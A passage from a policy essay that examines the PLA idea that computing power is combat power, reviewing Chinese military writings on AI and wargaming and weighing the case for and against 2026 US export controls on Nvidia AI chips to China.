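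The other essay, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang's *更加逼真地预演战争* (2020) ("Rehearsing war more realistically"), is about wargames. It argues that war contains so much chance that even the average of many simulated battles may be far from what happens. Better data and models can remove mistakes but not this randomness. More computing therefore shows a commander more of the possible outcomes but not which one will occur. Hu and Wang would use wargames to understand a problem rather than to predict results.

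They also claim that wargaming became less effective as computers took it over, because the program determines the course of the game and leaves people little room to intervene. Their evidence is thin. They cite famous games from before the computer age, including those for Pearl Harbor and Midway. Midway is an odd choice because it shows that human intervention can also spoil a game. During the rehearsal, the Japanese admiral Ugaki Matome overruled an umpire and reduced Japan's simulated losses, and Japan then lost the real battle.

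PLA wargaming seems to have moved away from Xu and Yang's advice. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article in Taiwan's naval journal, Chang Chih-wei describes games built around data and competing algorithms, and names two decision systems, 戰顱 ("War Skull") and 先知 ("Prophet"). He fears the PLA could use them to see through the concealment Taiwan's navy relies on to preserve its forces. He proposes deceiving the systems and corrupting their data, which would exploit the weakness Xu and Yang had pointed out.

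Jia and Wang dispute that intelligentized warfare is a new kind of war. They argue that gunpowder, machines, integrated circuits and computers were each a whole class of technology that transformed warfare, while AI is only a branch of information technology. They see it as an "enabler" (赋能器) that works through the ships, aircraft and networks a military already has, and would call the result "informatization plus specialised intelligence". In their view, command centres, airfields and radar stations would still be as necessary as before and almost as vulnerable.

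They also argue that this kind of AI finds correlations in data and that better hardware doesn't change that. One of their examples is ALPHA, an American air-combat program that clearly outperformed experienced pilots in simulations in 2016 and could run on a $35 computer. If such a computer is enough, a large lead in computing may give little advantage in an air battle. But ALPHA was a finished program flying simulated aircraft, and training a large model takes far more computing. Part of the argument is also out of date, because Jia and Wang described AI in 2020 as suited to tasks with clear rules, such as board games and image recognition, and the general-purpose models of 2026 handle a much wider range of work. Their point about airfields and radar stations doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

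### Does the PLA expect too much of AI?

Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, examined about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization. Forty discussed military decision-making, 27 discussed unmanned weapons, and only ten discussed situational awareness, the step at which Li and Zhao gave computing power its main role.

The writers pointed out that battlefield intelligence arrives without the labels that machine learning often needs, and that enemies mix false information with true. They also argued that a system able to learn within minutes or seconds, fast enough to keep up with a battle, would need so much computing power that only quantum computing could provide it. If that is right, the slogan is a reason for pessimism, because no army has a quantum computer fit for the job.

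Other writers were hopeful because they expected a new form of war to make the old problems irrelevant. One recalled the horse manure that covered London's streets in the early twentieth century, a problem that disappeared with the horses without anyone solving it. Takagi worries about this faith in a new form of war. He compares it with the theory of Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist who argued in the 1920s that bombing alone could break an enemy's will. Takagi notes that no country surrendered solely because of strategic bombing in the Second World War, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns.

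Takagi himself gives a counter-example. Germany worked out its theory of armoured warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive, and used it to defeat France in 1940. This supports the PLA's theorists, because it shows that thinking ahead about an immature technology can bring large benefits. But it also counts against the slogan. France had more and better tanks than Germany, so anyone who believed that tanks were combat power would have expected France to win.

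The best reply to Takagi is that AI has already begun to prove useful in war. Zhang Xicheng writes that several recent conflicts have shown the first effects of intelligentization, though he names none of them. Ukraine is the obvious example, since both sides there have used drones whose onboard software can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The models have also improved greatly since 2023, when PLA writers were judging the ChatGPT of that year, so some of the limits they listed are now less severe. This is good evidence that military AI is more than hype, but it is weaker support for a race to build the biggest data centres, because the drones' targeting software runs on the drones themselves.

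The PLA's own successes are similarly modest, and the two examples here did not require a new form of war. According to Xu Xiaolong, staff officers who once needed several days to draw up a supply plan can now choose among several plans within minutes. Sun and Cheng describe an exercise in which soldiers noticed from their data that a patch of "lawn" had changed shape repeatedly within a few hours, concluded that people were responsible, and found the "enemy" there.

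Heavy investment in AI also does not prove that the PLA overestimates it. Xu and Yang describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which no great power dares to fall behind, so each adopts systems it knows may be unreliable. An army in that position would buy computing power even if its planners privately shared most of Takagi's doubts.

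## What the slogan shows in the dispute over chip exports

American companies design most of the chips that train large AI models, so the US government can influence how much computing power Chinese buyers get. In 2026 it loosened its export rules, then tightened them.

### The rules in December 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain tools for making them, as its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts. The Bureau revised the rules a year later, and said in a press release that they were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". President Donald Trump began to loosen the policy in 2025. After a summit with Xi, he said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200,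 a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials previously applied a "presumption of denial", refusing almost every application. They now decide case by case for the H200 and weaker chips. An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that shipments to China will be no more than half of those to American users. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users from reaching them over a network. The separate restrictions on military users still apply.

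Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, remain off limits. Chinese companies also cannot avoid the rules by buying through a foreign branch, because exporters need licences for those sales too, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

In November the American government moved to restrict the renting of computing power abroad. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a rule for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The data centres have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain American licences, or they may lose access to future chips. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences as well, unless an American company runs the data centre. The licence requirement exempts systems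 used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department considers less of a threat. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then halted even these permitted shipments without explaining why. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. None of the bills is law yet, but one would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months,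 and no president could approve them in that time.

### An argument nobody prominent has made

The slogan seems to support a simple argument for these rules, that if the PLA itself regards computing power as combat power, selling chips to China makes the PLA stronger. But no prominent official, lawmaker or think tank appears to have quoted the slogan for this purpose. CSBA comes closest when it reports that Chinese strategists expect a race for the fastest computers, but it describes Chinese thinking and does not argue for a particular chip rule.

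Supporters of export controls usually argue from what the chips can do. According to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026), American lawmakers told Reuters that Nvidia's best chips could speed up Chinese work on weapons design, intelligence analysis and military modernization. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) urge Congress to close loopholes for the sake of prosperity and winning the AI race.

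The argument from the slogan needs five claims:

1. The slogan reflects what Chinese military planners believe.
2. What they believe is true.
3. The chips under control are what the PLA lacks.
4. The controls keep those chips from the PLA.
5. The military gain to the United States and its allies is worth the cost.

The slogan is evidence only for the first claim. Supporters of export controls could make their case without that claim, because a chip that makes an army stronger does so whatever its officers believe. If the officers are wrong about the military value of computing power, selling them chips would mainly lead them to waste money.

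### Do planners believe it?

Some PLA authors clearly believe something like the slogan, though the leadership has not adopted it. Beijing's actions on chips are better evidence of its views than essays about them, and its handling of the H200 is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the slogan.

Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 performs roughly one petaflop at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. China's reported AI computing capacity in March 2026 was 1.882 million petaflops. If that total uses the same precision, the chips in Hong Kong would have raised it by almost a third.

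The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high, because Nvidia's $2.4 billion would then work out to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the H200's usual price. But if computing power simply were combat power, leaving even 100,000 chips in storage would mean leaving a lot of combat power unused.

Beijing's reason, according to the same report, is that it wants to depend less on American technology. That suggests a narrower belief that computing power is a military asset when a rival can't cut it off. A planner who thinks this way may accept less computing power now in return for a Chinese supply later, whereas a literal reading of the slogan would favor more computing power now.

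### Is the belief true?

The slogan is true only where computing is the slowest step, which is rare in PLA Daily's reports. No public source measures how much fighting strength an additional chip gives the PLA.

A supporter of controls can reply that much of the military benefit arises far from any headquarters. Engineers use computers to design aircraft and missiles years before a war, and jammed links or commanders who distrust algorithms won't hinder that work. This argument seems to merit more weight than the battlefield one, because there are fewer steps between the chip and the result. It also concerns weapons laboratories, which the slogan and the essays around it hardly discuss.

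### Does the PLA lack these chips?

Institutions close to the PLA certainly want advanced American chips. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reported for Reuters that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s from a local supplier in October for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on an American blacklist since 2001. It also signed five contracts with Chinese companies this year to rent computing capacity that included H200s. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records and found other universities and institutes doing the same, some with links to the defence industry.

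Other news organisations found a similar pattern. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, including two with known military ties that had bought them in the few months before the report. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports the same of a blacklisted national computing centre. In June, 台灣大紀元's *傳陸共軍背景大學獲H200算力* (2026) reported that more universities that work with the military industry had sought Nvidia chips after the January rule. Bloomberg counted at least seven university laboratories that month.

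These records provide the contract evidence missing from PLA Daily's stories. They show real demand but are weaker evidence of need. Two H200s amount to about a millionth of China's reported capacity. A research group could use them to run models or adapt a small one, but not to train a large one. The rented capacity could matter more, because a laboratory can rent many chips for a month without owning any. The buyers are universities, where civilian and military research may share machines, so a purchase order does not show which project used the chips.

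Opponents of controls can point out that the armed forces probably need far less computing power than China's internet companies. If the PLA needed 1% of the national total, a share invented here for illustration, it would need about 19,000 H200s. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received around 10,000 by November, so a government that put its army first could meet that need with the chips of two of them. Controls that reduced the total would then hurt civilian users long before they hurt the PLA.

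The reply is that an army also benefits from computing it doesn't own. Civilian companies train the general models and employ many of the engineers that military projects draw on, and both would improve more slowly if the companies had fewer chips. That is plausible, but it makes the link between a chip and a weapon less direct. It also conflicts with the November exemption. Alibaba is an online retailer and one of China's leading AI developers, so the exemption's effect depends heavily on how the Commerce Department decides which of Alibaba's systems are for retail.

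**Domestic and older chips.** China's AI capacity more than doubled in a year despite the controls. The state is joining its data centres into a national computing network, so that a job can run wherever there is spare capacity or cheap electricity. Chinese companies such as Huawei make their own AI processors. The controls matter even less for drones, whose small onboard processors usually fall well below the performance that American rules restrict.

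But a national total adds together chips of very different quality. A large training run needs processors with fast memory and fast links between them, so the January rule limits memory speed as well as processing performance. A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but this uses more electricity and leads to more breakdowns. Software is also an obstacle, because researchers have written much of their code for Nvidia's programming tools, and moving it to a Chinese chip takes time that a small university laboratory may not have. This could explain why such laboratories go through middlemen for a few H200s even though Huawei's processors are legally on sale.

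The PLA's writers give only modest support to the claim that there is a shortage. Du and colleagues report a shortfall in computing, but they don't say that closing it would require foreign chips.

### Do the controls keep the chips away?

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its findings, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about a million chips if each draws around 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. An American official told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong under licence, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). If both accounts are right, smuggling had supplied far more computing power by July than the January rule had.

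Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes American and Singaporean inquiries into the company, and Malaysia is investigating whether buyers re-exported chips from its territory. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

Renting was a wider gap, and it needed no smuggling. A Chinese developer could train a model on American chips in Malaysia and bring home only the finished file. The November rule targets this practice and seems to be having an effect. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. The firm expects that Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run them abroad. If training at home pushes them towards domestic chips, that would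 be the opposite of what an American official would want.

Export controls work best against large purchases, because a company that wants 50,000 chips in one building needs a big power supply, many technicians and a supplier willing to take the risk, all of which investigators can notice. It is harder to notice a laboratory buying two chips from a local dealer. Known military buyers have mostly bought or rented on a small scale, so the controls are weakest against the customers whose work worries Washington most.

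Finished models are also easier to distribute than chips. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in November, so anyone can download it, including a PLA laboratory that could never have trained it. The laboratory would still need chips to run the model, and at least one PLA software team refuses ready-made models, a restriction the PLA imposes on itself.

The gap between the two countries' models is now small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI, a research group, put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a skill with more direct military use. Nobody knows how far ahead Chinese developers would be without the four years of controls, so the small gap does not show that the controls achieved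 little. Some of the models that closed the gap may also have been trained on smuggled or rented American chips. The small gap is therefore better evidence of leaks, clever engineering or both than of American chips being unimportant.

### Is it worth the cost?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, made the best-known case for selling chips to China, arguing that sales would preserve American technological leadership and keep Chinese customers reliant on American products. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling surrender of the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". On this view, export controls sacrifice both revenue and leverage, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei instead and so fund its efforts to catch up.

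Events in 2026 count against part of Huang's argument. Washington reopened the market in January and Beijing closed most of it again, so an offer of American chips was not enough to stop the drive for self-reliance. A defender of Huang could answer that Beijing had already learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American chips, and that ten months of sales could not undo this. Both may be right, since the controls probably sped up a policy that Beijing would have followed anyway, though perhaps with less money and urgency.

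Under the January compromise, Washington would sell Chinese developers limited quantities of a chip one generation behind the best, hoping to earn money without letting them catch up. This plan had its own problem, because Beijing could see as well as Washington could that a supplier's leverage comes from being able to stop the supply.

The controls also burden countries that have no part in the dispute. Data-centre operators in Malaysia and Thailand must now ask a US government office for permission to serve some of their largest customers. The controls do diplomatic harm as well, since Washington issued the November rule on the day Trump left for talks with Xi during a fragile trade truce.

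Nobody has measured the military gain to be weighed against all this. The gain may still exist, and a government may reasonably guard against a danger it can't quantify. The case for refusing chips to laboratories that design missiles is fairly good, because the military use is plain and very little trade is lost. The case for refusing them to every Chinese company is weaker, because the cost is large and the benefit depends on all the uncertain steps between a civilian data centre and a battle. The slogan doesn't help a government choose between these policies, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of computing power.

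### How each side reads the other

Beijing publicly describes the controls as economic aggression. When Congress moved in July to put chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One would expect this from a government that wants sympathy from other chip-buying countries. It also lets Beijing avoid conceding that the PLA has any use for the chips.

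A Chinese officer could instead read the same rules as support for the slogan. The Commerce Department's phrase "critical for military advantage" is close to the slogan's meaning, and the US government enforces the rules with licences and criminal investigations. The PLA's leadership has said nothing as explicit about computing power. An officer asking for a larger computing budget might therefore make a stronger case by quoting the US government than by quoting PLA Daily.

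An American official could then quote the officer. Each side would take the other's words as confirmation from a well-informed rival, although neither would have learned anything new about whether computing power wins battles. This kind of mutual suspicion is enough to sustain the prisoner's dilemma that Xu and Yang describe.

Translation makes it easier for an anxious reader in Washington to mistake the title of the civilian commentary from Chongqing, "Computing power is also national power", for a statement of military strategy. A reader in Beijing will have similar reason for alarm if an American bill on commercial chip sales becomes law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act.
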